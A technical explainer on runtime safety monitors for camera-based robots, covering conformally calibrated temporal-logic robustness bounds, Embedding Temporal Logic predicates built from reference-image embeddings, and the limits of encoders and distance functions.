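Suppose the network estimates the robustness of two atoms as 0.8 and 0.5 m, with errors of at most 0.3 m. The true values are then at least 0.5 and 0.2 m. The robustness of "both hold" is the smaller of the two values, so the monitor certifies that it is at least 0.2 m. The robustness of "at least one holds" is the larger, so the monitor certifies that it is at least 0.5 m. Neither bound needs its own calibration, because taking a minimum or maximum cannot increase the largest error.

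The calibration for the whole fragment works as follows:

1. For each atom in a calibration run, compute how far the estimate exceeds the true value. Underestimates count as zero, since they cannot make a lower bound too high.
2. Divide each error by a scale chosen for that atom, so that errors in metres and in metres per second are comparable.
3. Take the largest result as the run's score.
4. Apply the conformal rule to the scores of all calibration runs to obtain a number $C$.
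5. During operation, subtract $C$ times its scale from each atom's estimate, and evaluate the formula on the results.

For a tolerated error rate of 10%, all 70 lower bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 90%. When they do, the bound for every formula in the fragment also holds, no matter how many formulas the operator tries. This method needs nine calibration runs for that guarantee, although so few would usually give a wide margin. A union bound over the 70 atoms would need at least 699 runs.

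Formulas in the fragment cannot contain "not". Negation reverses the sign of the robustness, so a lower bound on "the robot is near" would become an upper bound on "the robot is not near". An engineer who needs the negated condition has to include it as a separate predicate.

One badly estimated atom can widen the margin for the entire fragment. Hoxha and colleagues therefore also compute a margin for a single formula, using only the errors in the values that the formula depends on. When the operator changes the formula, the monitor recomputes the margin from stored calibration errors, without new data or retraining. The single-formula margin is never wider than the fragment-wide one, but its guarantee covers only that formula. If an operator monitors three formulas with separate 90% guarantees, the probability that all three bounds hold could be as low as 70%. Hoxha and colleagues report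 only single-formula margins from their experiments.

### A random moment or a whole run

The 90% can be the probability that the bound holds at one randomly chosen step of a new run (a *random-time* guarantee) or at every step of the run (an *episodewise* guarantee). For a random-time guarantee, the team calibrates on one random step from each calibration run. For an episodewise guarantee, the team scores each calibration run by its largest error at any step.

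If the bound is too high at 10 of the 100 steps in every run, a 90% random-time guarantee holds but an episodewise guarantee fails in every run. Those ten steps may be the ones that matter most, such as the second in which a pedestrian walks in front of the robot. A random-time guarantee is enough to estimate how much of a fleet's operating time was safe, but an episodewise guarantee is better for a monitor that has to stop a robot before a collision.

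### Results at a crossroad and in traffic

The first experiment simulates a robot crossing a junction while three pedestrians converge on it. A conventional safety controller steers the robot, so the experiment tests the monitor rather than a learned policy. The monitor receives overhead images of 64 by 64 pixels, some with fog, noise or compression. Its seven predicates concern the robot's clearance in several directions, its speed and whether it has reached its goal. The experiment used 5,000 runs for training, 1,000 for calibration and 500 for testing.

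The second experiment uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains recorded movements of real traffic. Each scenario lasts 8.8 seconds, or 88 steps. The team had 50,000 scenarios for training, 1,066 for calibration and 567 for testing. The images are again only 64 by 64 pixels, and they are bird's-eye views that the team rendered from the recorded movements, not camera images.

For comparison, the team built a monitor that estimates each predicate with the same encoder and uses a union bound. The table gives results for "enough clearance in front throughout the window" with a 90% random-time guarantee. Each entry shows the margin and, in brackets, the share of steps the monitor certified as safe.

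| Test | Earlier steps in the window | Semantic basis | Rolling monitor | Union bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroad | 1 | 0.33 (98.9%) | 0.21 (98.6%) | 1.36 (86.7%) |
| Crossroad | 4 | 0.39 (96.7%) | 0.38 (95.8%) | 3.76 (55.9%) |
| Crossroad | 16 | 0.56 (87.4%) | 2.25 (60.0%) | 6.68 (36.2%) |
| Waymo | 1 | 0.81 (98.1%) | 0.91 (98.1%) | 2.01 (90.2%) |
| Waymo | 4 | 0.82 (96.9%) | 1.64 (91.0%) | 3.00 (79.2%) |
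| Waymo | 16 | 1.91 (85.5%) | 2.94 (74.4%) | 5.49 (46.4%) |

In the crossroad experiment, the rolling monitor has the smaller error margin for windows of up to about three earlier steps. For the longest window, the semantic basis has a margin one quarter the size of the rolling monitor's. On the Waymo data, the semantic basis has the smaller margin at every window length. In both experiments, the bounds held in more than 90% of cases for every formula, as the guarantee requires.

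The rolling monitor's error margin grows with the length of the window because its score is the largest error at any step in the window. Suppose the true clearance margins at three steps are 2.0, 0.5 and 1.5 m, and the estimates are 2.9, 0.6 and 1.6 m. The estimated minimum is wrong by only 0.1 m, but the score is 0.9 m, the error at the first step, which doesn't affect the minimum. The semantic-basis network predicts the minimum directly, so its score is only the error in that prediction.

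One could also calibrate the rolling monitor on the error in the formula's final value, as in the direct method of Lindemann and colleagues. That error cannot exceed the largest error at a single step, so the margin would be no wider and could be much narrower. The comparison omits this variant, so it is hard to tell how much of the fourfold difference comes from predicting the semantic basis and how much from calibrating at a different point.

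The margins are much larger with an episodewise guarantee. For front clearance at the crossroad, the semantic basis has margins of 5.61 to 5.82, and the rolling monitor has a margin of 6.67 at all three window lengths. On the Waymo data, the margins are 5.96 to 8.78 for the semantic basis and 4.27 for the rolling monitor at every window length. The rolling monitor's margin no longer depends on the window because its score is already the largest error in the whole run. The paper's text describes the rolling monitor as better on both benchmarks under this guarantee, but its table shows this only for Waymo.

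The stronger guarantee makes the monitor much less useful. At the crossroad, with four earlier steps in the window, the semantic-basis monitor certifies 49.8% of steps instead of 96.7%, although the requirement held at practically every step. A robot that stopped whenever its monitor did not certify a step would be stationary about half the time.

### Unsafe steps that the monitor certifies

The front-clearance results show how often the monitor can confirm that the requirement holds, but not whether it detects violations, because there were hardly any. The same is true of a lane-change rule on the Waymo data that requires clearance in front and on both sides. The team reports no false certifications for this rule, but it held at almost every step.

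The predicate $p_s$, one of three the team classes as safety-critical, is a harder test. The requirement that it hold throughout a five-step window was violated at about 4% of steps. With the random-time guarantee, the semantic-basis monitor certified 31.9% of those unsafe steps as safe, and the rolling monitor certified 10.4%.

This does not contradict the 90% guarantee, which is an average over safe and unsafe steps. If only 4% of steps are unsafe, a monitor could wrongly certify all of them as safe and still have a correct bound at more than 90% of all steps. The semantic basis has the slightly smaller margin here and certifies more safe steps, but it also misses three times as many violations. When a danger is rare, an engineer should therefore check the error rate on unsafe steps and not choose a monitor by its margin alone.

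Under the episodewise guarantee, neither monitor certified any unsafe step in the tests, but the semantic-basis monitor certified only 52.0% of all steps for this requirement, and the rolling monitor 46.1%. A requirement combining all three safety-critical predicates held at 34% of steps. Even with its random-time guarantee, the semantic-basis monitor certified only 2.6% of all steps for this combined requirement, and under the episodewise guarantee neither monitor certified any.

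### What the method requires

Training and calibration need images paired with the true physical state. A simulator provides the state automatically, and the Waymo data contain the positions of all road users. For a robot arm in a kitchen, someone would have to measure the positions of people and objects while the camera records, perhaps with markers and a tracking system. The monitor needs only images during operation, but it needs new calibration data if conditions change.

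Zhao and colleagues offer a partial solution for changed conditions. If the change alters the probability of any event by at most $\varepsilon$ (a bound on the total variation distance), the monitor must calibrate for a stricter rate of about $\delta - \varepsilon$ to keep an error rate of $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it would calibrate for 0.15. If $\varepsilon$ is as large as $\delta$, no finite margin is enough.

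The team tried this on a simulated arm that had to show a box to an inspector and then put it down. They shifted the range of the box's starting positions by one centimetre in each of two directions, and estimated $\varepsilon$ as 0.051 for the direct method and 0.076 for the indirect one. Moving to another room would probably change the images far more. The engineer also has to know $\varepsilon$ in advance or estimate it from runs under the new conditions, as the team did with 800 runs from each setting.

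The predicates are fixed before training. To add "the cup is upright", an engineer would have to record the cup's tilt in the training and calibration runs, then retrain the part of the network that makes the predictions. A new time window is a smaller change. The rolling monitor can use it immediately if it fits within the stored history, but the semantic-basis monitor needs new atoms unless the window is already in its dictionary.

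Some monitors need less detailed labels. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) use recent images to predict a calibrated probability that a vision-controlled car will stay on its track. They train on states labelled safe or unsafe, so they don't need a robustness value for each run. But the result is again a probability for one fixed property, without a physical margin or a formula that an operator can change.

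The measurements are laborious when requirements refer to recognised objects. "The cup is on the tray" could become a condition on the cup's height above the tray and its horizontal distance from the tray's centre, but someone would then have to measure both in thousands of runs. Kapoor and colleagues avoid these measurements by defining such a predicate with a reference image.

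## Embedding Temporal Logic: predicates as distances to reference images

In Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL), an engineer can define the predicate "the cup is on the tray" by photographing a cup on the tray. The predicate is true whenever the embedding of the robot's camera image is close enough to the embedding of that photograph. ETL combines such predicates into formulas in the same way as ordinary temporal logic.

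Kapoor and colleagues proposed ETL in March 2025 for specifying and planning robot tasks. Their planner uses a *world model*, a network that predicts the next embedding from recent embeddings and an action. The planner samples many random action sequences, predicts the resulting embeddings, and computes the robustness of the ETL formula on each predicted trace. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, and the planner starts again from the new camera image. In a simulated house, the planner guided a robot to two rooms in a required order, using only a picture of each room as the goal. The evidence is preliminary because the team scored success by distance in the same embedding space the planner was optimising, and otherwise showed only example images.

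In a second paper, from May 2026, Kapoor and colleagues build a runtime monitor from the logic. It evaluates the formula on the frames recorded so far and makes no predictions.

### One frame, from camera to verdict

In the 2026 paper's example, a robot arm approaches an object, and the specification is "always not grasped". A real task would more likely require the grasp, but the formula is short and shows every step. The reference images show the object while the gripper is not holding it. The monitor processes frame 15 as follows:

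1. Before the run, the encoder has turned each reference image into a target embedding.
2. The camera takes frame 15, and the same encoder turns it into the embedding $z_{15}$.
3. The monitor computes the distance from $z_{15}$ to each target embedding. Suppose there are three targets, at distances of 0.427, 0.466 and 0.512 (the paper gives only the smallest).
4. It combines the distances into one number, here by taking the minimum, 0.427.
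5. It compares this number with the threshold, 0.409. The frame is too far from every reference image, so "not grasped" is false.
6. It evaluates "always not grasped" on all the frames so far. One false frame is enough to violate the formula.
7. It outputs −1 and raises an alarm.

The margin of the predicate is the threshold minus the distance, and the robustness of "always" is the smallest margin so far. Over the four frames in the example, this gives:

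| Frame | Distance to nearest target | Margin | Robustness of "always not grasped" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.327 | 0.082 | 0.082 | +1 |
| 13 | 0.374 | 0.035 | 0.035 | +1 |
| 14 | 0.403 | 0.006 | 0.006 | +1 |
| 15 | 0.427 | −0.018 | −0.018 | −1 |

The paper reports the last margin as −0.019, probably because the team subtracted unrounded numbers. The margin shrinks for several frames before the alarm, so a controller could react early, as it could when the distance to a person shrinks. But these are distances between embeddings, and nobody can convert 0.006 into millimetres between finger and object.

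### The five parts of a predicate

Kapoor and colleagues define an embedding predicate by five parts:

- the *target set* $Z_{target}$, which contains the target embeddings;
- the *distance function* $d$, such as the straight-line distance between two vectors;
- the *threshold* $\epsilon$;
- the *comparison* $\bowtie$, which is "at most" or "at least", or a strict version of either;
- the *aggregation* $a$, which turns the distances to all the targets into one number, usually by taking their minimum or maximum.

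For the current embedding $z$, the monitor computes

$$\delta(z) = a\big(\{\,d(z, z_g) \mid z_g \in Z_{target}\,\}\big)$$

and the predicate is true exactly if $\delta(z) \bowtie \epsilon$. The choice of encoder and distance function determines which situations a predicate can tell apart, and the threshold determines where it draws the line.

The meaning of the aggregation depends on the comparison:

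| | Distance at most $\epsilon$ | Distance greater than $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | near at least one target | far from every target |
| Maximum | near every target | far from at least one target |

Requiring the minimum distance to be at most a threshold suits a concept whose appearance varies. An engineer might supply photographs of the cup in several places on the tray and under different lighting, and the predicate is true if the current image resembles any of them. Adding photographs can only make the predicate true more often, which reduces missed detections but can add false ones.

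Requiring the maximum distance to be at most $\epsilon$ has the opposite effect, because each additional target makes the predicate harder to satisfy and can even make it impossible. With straight-line distance, if two targets are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, no image can be within $\epsilon$ of both. An engineer who chose the maximum for the varied cup photographs might therefore get a predicate that is never true.

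For hazards, the natural choice is to require the minimum distance to be greater than the threshold, which keeps the robot's view away from every hazard image. All the targets in one predicate share a threshold, so if fire needs a wider margin than broken glass, the engineer has to write two predicates and join them with "and".

An engineer can express a negative condition such as "not grasped" in two ways. The grasp example requires the image to be *near* pictures of an object that the gripper is not holding. One could instead require it to be *far* from pictures of an object in the gripper. The two versions differ when the image resembles neither set. If a sleeve covers the camera, the first version is false and the monitor raises an alarm, while the second is true and the monitor raises none. The first is usually better for a safety requirement, although it also raises false alarms in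 harmless situations that the engineer did not photograph.

### Formulas for common tasks

ETL formulas combine predicates with "not", "and" and "until", from which "eventually" and "always" are defined as in linear temporal logic. The formulas below cover common robot tasks, and most come from Kapoor and colleagues' 2025 proposal. In these formulas, $z$ stands for the current embedding, $z_g$ for a goal and $z_a$ for something to avoid.

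| Task | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | $F\,(d(z,z_g)\le\epsilon_g)$ | find the victim |
| Avoid | $G\,(d(z,z_a)>\epsilon_a)$ | stay away from fire |
| Reach-avoid | $F\,(d(z,z_g)\le\epsilon_g)\wedge G\,(d(z,z_a)>\epsilon_a)$ | find the victim and stay away from fire |
| Sequence | $F\,\big(d(z,z_1)\le\epsilon_1\wedge F\,(d(z,z_2)\le\epsilon_2)\big)$ | visit the kitchen, then the hall |
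| Stability | $F\,G\,(d(z,z_g)\le\epsilon_g)$ | a drone reaches a viewpoint and stays there |

In one table of the 2025 paper, the avoid formula reads $d(z,z_a)+\epsilon_a>0$. The plus sign must be a misprint for a minus sign, because a distance plus a positive threshold is always greater than zero, so no image could violate the formula.

The sequence formula allows the robot to visit the hall first, as long as it returns there after the kitchen. Because "eventually" includes the present moment, a single frame that satisfies both predicates also satisfies the whole formula. Rooms do not overlap on a map, but the embedding of a view through the kitchen door into the hall may be within the threshold of both reference images. The monitor would then report a completed sequence before the robot has entered either room. Tighter thresholds make this less likely but increase missed detections.

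### What counts as a correct monitor

A monitor can evaluate its formula correctly and still output a wrong verdict about the world. Kapoor and colleagues therefore compare it with a *ground-truth monitor*, which evaluates a corresponding formula on the true state. For "the cup is on the tray", the ground-truth formula might use the positions of the cup and tray in a simulator. An ETL monitor is *semantically correct* if its output equals the ground-truth monitor's output on every prefix of every run.

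This standard is strict, since a single wrong output in one frame of one run fails it. The formal definition also applies only to an ETL formula that already agrees with the ground-truth formula on every prefix. Nearly all the difficulty is therefore in finding target images and thresholds that produce such a formula. After that, the monitor only has to compute the formula correctly. In experiments, the team measures how often the two monitors agree.

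If every predicate has the correct truth value in every frame, every formula built from those predicates is correct too. But a formula can also be correct when some of its predicates are wrong in some frames. For example, once the robot has really reached its goal, later errors in the goal predicate no longer affect "eventually". A high score on a whole formula may therefore hide a poor predicate, which could fail in a different formula.

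### States that share an embedding

Under this definition of correctness, an ETL monitor for "holding" can be correct only if the encoder gives different embeddings to states where the gripper holds the cup and states where it does not. Suppose the gripper holds the cup in state $s$ but not in $s'$, and both states produce the same embedding. Consider two one-frame runs, one in each state. The ETL monitor receives the same vector in both, so it must give the same output. The ground-truth monitor outputs +1 in the first run and −1 in the second, so the ETL monitor is wrong in one of them.

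The predicate therefore assigns the same truth value to any two states that share an embedding. If their true values differ, no choice of targets, distance function, threshold or aggregation can make the predicate correct for both. The clearest case is the cup hidden behind the gripper.

Camera noise alone makes exactly equal embeddings rare for real images, but similar embeddings cause much the same problem. In recordings of real robot arms, Kapoor and colleagues tested a predicate for "released", which was true if the gripper was open and had held an object earlier. The gripper is also open while the arm approaches the object, and images from the two phases look alike. The predicate was wrong in most of the frames it flagged.

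A larger set of reference images would not have solved this, because the two phases differ in what happened earlier, which the current image may not show. The engineer can instead express the order of events in the formula, by defining one predicate for "holding" and another for "open" and writing $F(\textit{holding}\wedge F\,\textit{open})$. An open gripper during the approach does not satisfy this formula, which requires a hold first. In general, an embedding predicate should describe only what a single image shows, and temporal operators should supply the history. Another option is an encoder that also uses earlier frames, so that the same view can have different embeddings before and after a grasp.

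When the history doesn't help either, the monitor should be able to report that the predicate's value is unknown. ETL has no such value, because every distance is on one side of the threshold or the other. An engineer could add one by collecting images of ambiguous scenes as another target set and treating the predicate as unknown near them. The formula then needs additional verdicts, which *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* supplies. Suppose the requirement is "always holding the cup" and the predicate is unknown in one frame. A later drop can still violate the requirement, but the monitor can no longer confirm that it is satisfied, since the cup may have left the gripper in the unclear frame. The paper has a verdict for this case, which means that the result is unknown and the monitor will never be able to conclude that the requirement is satisfied.

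### "Not yet" and "violated"

The ETL monitor outputs +1 if the robustness of the formula on the frames so far is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. Kapoor and colleagues describe a negative value as an alert that the run violates the specification. This is right for "always", but for "eventually" a negative value only means that the condition has not been met yet.

The convention probably comes from the planning version. A planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead, and if none of the predicted images resembles the goal, a negative score is a good reason to prefer another plan. The monitor uses the same definition but lets the trace end at the current frame, so it judges an unfinished run as if it were complete. For the formulas above, the two outputs have these meanings:

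| Task | −1 means | +1 means |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | not reached yet | reached, permanently |
| Avoid | violated, permanently | no violation yet |
| Reach-avoid | not reached yet, or violated, or both | reached, with no violation yet |
| Sequence | not completed yet | completed, permanently |
| Stability | the latest frame is away from the target | the latest frame is near the target |

The reach-avoid row is the most dangerous case. Suppose the rescue robot's best margin for the victim so far is −0.20 and its smallest margin for fire is 0.05. The robustness of the combined formula is the smaller of these, −0.20. In the next frame the robot comes closer to the victim but enters the fire, so the margins become −0.15 and −0.10. The robustness rises to −0.15 and the output stays at −1, although the robot has just broken the safety requirement. Running separate monitors for the goal and the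 hazard avoids this.

Measuring semantic correctness does not reveal the problem, because the ground-truth monitor also has only two outputs and gives the same output for "not yet" as for a violation. An ETL monitor can agree with the ground-truth monitor on every prefix and still raise an alarm from the first frame of every successful run.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart argue in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* that two truth values give misleading results at runtime. In their example, nothing bad may happen in a program before an initialisation function has run. Until then, the requirement is neither satisfied nor violated, and a tester needs to know this.

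Adding the third verdict, "undecided", to ETL takes little effort. Once the distances have become true-or-false values, an ETL formula is an ordinary formula of linear temporal logic, so the engineer can pass these values to a standard three-valued monitor. Such monitors are often small, and almost all of those that Bauer and colleagues built for a collection of common specifications had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total. In the rescue example, a three-valued monitor starts with "undecided" and changes to "violated" as soon as the image matches a picture of fire.

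Even a three-valued monitor needs a deadline to detect that a robot is stuck. The published syntax of ETL has neither time limits nor an operator for "at the next step", so a formula cannot specify a number of frames. The deadline has to come from an extension, such as the time windows of signal temporal logic.

With a deadline, the monitor can also give a useful numerical output. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, compute the range of robustness values that the finished run could still have. The run satisfies the formula if the whole range is positive and violates it if the whole range is negative. Otherwise the verdict is open. In their tests on simulated systems, this added less than 1% to the running time. It usually saved 10 to 20% of the simulation time, because a simulation could stop once the verdict was certain.

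The method carries over to embeddings. The best possible future frame is identical to the target, so its distance is 0 and its margin equals the threshold. Take the margins from a reach example in the 2025 paper, rounded to three places, and suppose that the threshold is 0.4 and that the robot must reach the goal by the fourth frame:

| Frame | Margin | ETL monitor | Robustness still possible | Verdict with deadline |
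|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.046 | −1 | −0.046 to 0.4 | undecided |
| 2 | −0.053 | −1 | −0.046 to 0.4 | undecided |
| 3 | 0.083 | +1 | 0.083 to 0.4 | satisfied |
| 4 | 0.054 | +1 | 0.083 | satisfied |

The two-valued monitor raises an alarm in the first two frames of a successful run. With the deadline, the verdict stays open until the robot reaches the goal. If no frame had come close enough, the range would have shrunk to a single negative number at frame 4, and the verdict would have been "violated".

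Stability needs a deadline even more. On a finite trace, the robustness of $F\,G\,p$ is the margin of the latest frame, because "from some point on" can refer to that frame alone. The ETL monitor therefore reports whether the drone is at its viewpoint now, which is little evidence that it will stay. Adding a third verdict, "undecided", does not help. A counterexample by Amjad and colleagues implies that no finite prefix can confirm or refute "eventually always", so a three-valued monitor would output "undecided" in every frame. A monitor can decide a version with time limits, such as "within ten seconds, the drone reaches the viewpoint and then stays there for five".

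### What ETL gains and loses against detectors

In ETL, an engineer can monitor a new concept, such as a half-open drawer or a towel in a heap, by supplying a reference image. The engineer does not have to train a detector or decide which objects and relations make up the concept. Kapoor and colleagues also allow a text description as a target, if the encoder places text and images in the same space.

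ETL does not need a vocabulary of labels, but each new predicate still needs labelled examples, because both calibration methods in the 2026 paper set the threshold from recorded runs in which the truth of the predicate is known for every frame. This probably takes far fewer examples than training a detector.

In exchange, the engineer can no longer refer to individual objects, because ETL has one embedding for the whole scene and no variables for the things in it. For example, the arm might be required to return the same cup it picked up. The final image is the same whether or not two identical cups have changed places, so no predicate on that image can distinguish the two cases. A tracker could, if it did not confuse the cups along the way.

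Counting is difficult for the same reason. "At least two cups are on the tray" is a short formula over detected objects. In ETL it would need reference images of two cups, three cups and so on, in various arrangements, and an encoder that places all of them away from images of a single cup. An ETL predicate also compares each frame only with fixed targets, so it cannot express that an object has moved since the previous frame. Logics over detections can express this by storing an earlier frame for comparison.

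The third loss is physical distance. An embedding distance of 0.1 does not correspond to any number of centimetres, and Kapoor and colleagues list interpreting such distances as an open problem. They suggest fine-tuning the encoder on image pairs whose physical distance is known. Alarms are also harder to explain, because a detector-based monitor can name the object and the rule it broke, while an ETL monitor can only show the current image beside the nearest reference image. For predicted traces, the team proposes decoding the embeddings into images that a person can inspect.

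An engineer can combine predicates from different logics in a single formula. For example, the half-metre rule can use a depth camera while "the cup is on the tray" uses a reference image. The verdict is correct if both predicates are, but the size of the combined robustness means little because the two margins have no common scale.

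## What an encoder and a distance function can tell apart

The encoder's training and the monitor's distance formula determine whether a held cup and a dropped one are at clearly different distances from the target. Training matters because it determines which differences between images produce large distances.

### How training arranges the embeddings

CLIP is trained on batches of captioned images. This *contrastive* training adjusts the network until each image's embedding points in nearly the same direction as the embedding of its own caption, and away from those of the other captions in the batch. Two images' embeddings therefore end up close together if similar captions would suit both images. "A robot arm in a kitchen" suits an image whether the gripper is open or closed, so the training does little to separate the two. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) adds that even words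 that appear in the captions can have no effect, because the most prominent things in an image are usually enough to match it with the right caption.

DINOv2 is *self-supervised*, meaning it is trained without captions or labels. Two copies of the network receive different crops of the same image, with the colours altered, and training makes their outputs agree. The resulting embeddings reflect shapes and textures that a caption would leave out.

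A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an image into a vector, called an embedding, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that vector. Training penalises errors across the whole image. A change in lighting alters nearly every pixel, while a slipping cup alters few, so the lighting change may well move the embedding further.

These three encoders usually process one image at a time. A world model also uses earlier images and the robot's actions, so its embedding can reflect that the gripper closed on a cup before the arm blocked the view.

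Two encoders can rank the same images differently by distance. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) measured how far artificially altered images were from real photographs of adverse conditions. With CLIP embeddings, images from an OpenAI model were closer to the real ones than images from a Qwen model (distances of 46.5 and 53.7). DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, reversed the order (96.8 and 85.4). The choice of layer within an encoder also affects the comparison. *AutoRASOR* (2026) describes a system that compares electron-microscope images using DINOv3's fifth layer, because later layers carry more information about a patch's position relative to the information they carry about its content.

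### Four ways to measure distance

Kapoor and colleagues considered four distances for ETL. Three of them compare two vectors $a$ and $b$:

- *L1* adds up the absolute differences: $\sum_i |a_i-b_i|$.
- *L2* is the straight-line distance: $\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$.
- *Cosine distance* depends only on the angle between the vectors: $1-\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$.

Suppose the target embedding is $(3,4)$. Each distance then selects a different nearest neighbour from the same three vectors:

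| Vector | L1 | L2 | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 7 | 5 | **0** |
| (5, 6) | 4 | **2.83** | 0.001 |
| (3, 7) | **3** | 3 | 0.028 |

The vector $(6,8)$ is twice the target, so it points in the same direction and its cosine distance is zero. L2 squares the differences, so the single large difference in $(3,7)$ counts more than the two smaller ones in $(5,6)$.

Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend cosine distance for contrastive embeddings and L2 for embeddings trained by reconstruction. This makes sense because contrastive training compares directions, while a decoder uses the size of every number. Cosine also suits DINOv3, whose training, according to *AutoRASOR*, places the features on a sphere. For a world model, the 2025 paper advises a distance that matches the training objective. The team departed from its own advice when it used cosine with a VAE on recordings of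 real robots. The choice between cosine and L2 does not matter if the monitor first scales every embedding to length 1, because the squared L2 distance is then exactly twice the cosine distance. For example, a cosine threshold of 0.08 and an L2 threshold of 0.4 then accept the same images.

The fourth distance needs more than one vector per image. Many encoders divide an image into small squares, called *patches*, and compute an embedding for each before *pooling* them into a single vector. *Chamfer distance* compares two sets of patch embeddings $A$ and $B$ by finding the best match for every patch:

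$$d_C(A,B)=\sum_{a\in A}\min_{b\in B}\|a-b\|^2+\sum_{b\in B}\min_{a\in A}\|a-b\|^2$$

In a toy example, an image consists of four patches, each represented by one number, with 5 for a patch of cup and 0 for a patch of table. The reference image is 5, 0, 0, 0.

| Current image | L2 | Chamfer |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 5 (cup at the other end) | 7.1 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 0, 0 (two cups) | 5 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 (no cup) | 5 | 25 |

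Chamfer distance is a good choice for checking "a cup is somewhere on the table", but unsuitable for "the cup is at the left end" or "there is only one cup". Real patch embeddings also contain some information about position and surroundings, so moving the cup or adding a second one would produce a small distance instead of zero.

### Heatmaps and plans in a simulated house

In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues compared the four distances on eight frames from Habitat, a simulator of indoor scenes. They encoded the frames with DINOv2 and drew a heatmap of all pairwise values for each distance. Frames 0 to 2, which show a fireplace and seating, formed one cluster, and frames 6 and 7, which show a dining area, formed another. Even the small change of viewpoint between frames 2 and 3 increased the distance. These results are encouraging for a predicate such as "the robot is in the dining area", but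 the frames differ in almost everything they show, so the results are not evidence that the distances can detect whether a cup is in a gripper.

The team then used three of the distances to plan routes through a simulated house. The table gives the robustness of each ETL formula.

| Distance used for planning | Visit one room | Visit either of two rooms | Visit two rooms in order |
|---|---|---|---|
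| L1 | 0.0031 | 0.0005 | −0.0336 |
| L2 | 0.0008 | 0.0035 | 0.0001 |
| Cosine | 0.0021 | −0.0046 | −0.0274 |

When the task was to visit two rooms in order, only L2 distance gave a positive score. With L1 and cosine distance, the robot reached the first room but not the second. (The paper's text gives the L1 score as −0.0036, probably a misprint for the −0.0336 in its table.) The team suggests that cosine distance treats slightly different perspectives as too similar to guide the planner.

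This is weak evidence for L2. The team computed every score in the table with L2, even for routes planned with L1 or cosine, because the world model was also trained with an L2 loss. This scoring may favour L2. A score of 0.0001 is also barely positive, and the table gives no spread over repeated runs.

The distance functions ranked differently in a second experiment, in which a simulated arm pushed loose granules into a target arrangement. The team scored the final arrangement by its chamfer distance from the goal, so lower is better. When the specification was to reach the goal while keeping the embedding more than a threshold away from eight unwanted arrangements, planning with L1 scored 0.82, planning with L2 scored 0.98 and planning with chamfer distance scored 1.32. The best distance function therefore depends on the task and the world model, so an engineer has to compare the candidates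 on recorded runs of the robot.

### The object's share of the image

A predicate about a cup uses an embedding of the cup, the table, the arm and the wall behind them. In *Beyond Resolution*, Meivar, Kedem and colleagues (2026) measured how much the embedding depends on the share of the image that an object fills. They pasted the same picture of an object, pixel for pixel, onto grey canvases of increasing size and encoded each one with DINOv3. The cosine similarity was 0.77 between the embeddings of the smallest canvas, which the object filled, and the largest, where it covered 1/36 of the canvas.

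In a larger test, the team rendered 3,021 objects from five distances and measured how well 12 encoders could match each object to its image at another distance. When the distance changed by a factor of 3.3, even the best encoder, SigLIP 2, ranked the right image first only 12.6% of the time. Cropping both images to the object removed more than 80% of the failures for 9 of the 12 encoders. In a test with fewer competing images, cropping reduced DINOv3's failure rate from 21.5% to 4.0%. Cropping helped less with CLIP and SigLIP 2, for which lost detail explained 41% and 56% of the failures, respectively.

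The object's position in the image matters too. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 17 CLIP-style models could match each photograph of an object on, under or beside a piece of furniture with the caption that named both. SigLIP chose correctly for 97.1% of the photographs with the object on the furniture, where it was usually near the centre of the image, but for only 69.6% of the others. One version of OpenCLIP fell from 65.7% to 10.5%, and all 17 models did worse when the object was away from the centre. The team confirmed the effect with artificial images in which only the object's position changed. In the CLIP models they analysed, the patch embeddings still contained information about the object, but pooling lost it.

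Large objects can hide small ones in the same way. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) shows images in which CLIP barely responds to a person because an aeroplane or a bus dominates the picture. Clutter has a similar effect. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports that once an image contains more than six to eight objects, its embedding is no closer to the names of those objects than an embedding of random noise is.

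Suppose moving a lamp shifts the embedding by 0.20, but removing the cup from the gripper shifts it by only 0.05. If a monitor uses one reference image, any threshold loose enough to accept the new lighting also accepts the empty gripper.

### Left and right, numbers, and "no"

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, tested whether ten encoders, including SigLIP 2, distinguish "A left of B" from "B left of A". On photographs of two objects, matching images with captions was no better than guessing. This could mean that the embedding contains no information about the order, or that the captions fail to reach it. To find out, the team split each embedding using the image's mirror reflection. If $z(I)$ is the embedding of the image and $z(FI)$ that of its reflection, the part that changes sign under reflection is

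$$z^-(I)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(I)-z(FI)\big)$$

A simple classifier trained on this part distinguished left from right with 77 to 99% accuracy, so the information was present for these photographs. In artificial images where two objects swapped places on a plain background, no classifier could reliably recover their order from the pooled embeddings of nine of the ten encoders, although the patches still contained it.

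An ETL monitor with reference images does not depend on captions, so it avoids the first problem but not the second. Even when the information is present, a distance uses it less well than a trained classifier, which can pick out a small but consistent difference. A distance combines that difference with every other difference between the images. The formula implies that the L2 distance between an image and its reflection is twice the length of $z^-$, so if $z^-$ is short, lighting can again have a larger effect than reflection.

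*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* finds that models count small numbers of objects better than large ones, and relates this to captions that say "several" or "a group of" instead of giving a number. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained classifiers to read the attributes of individual objects from CLIP's image embeddings, and their accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. A predicate for "one cup on the tray" that works when the table is clear might therefore fail when it is crowded.

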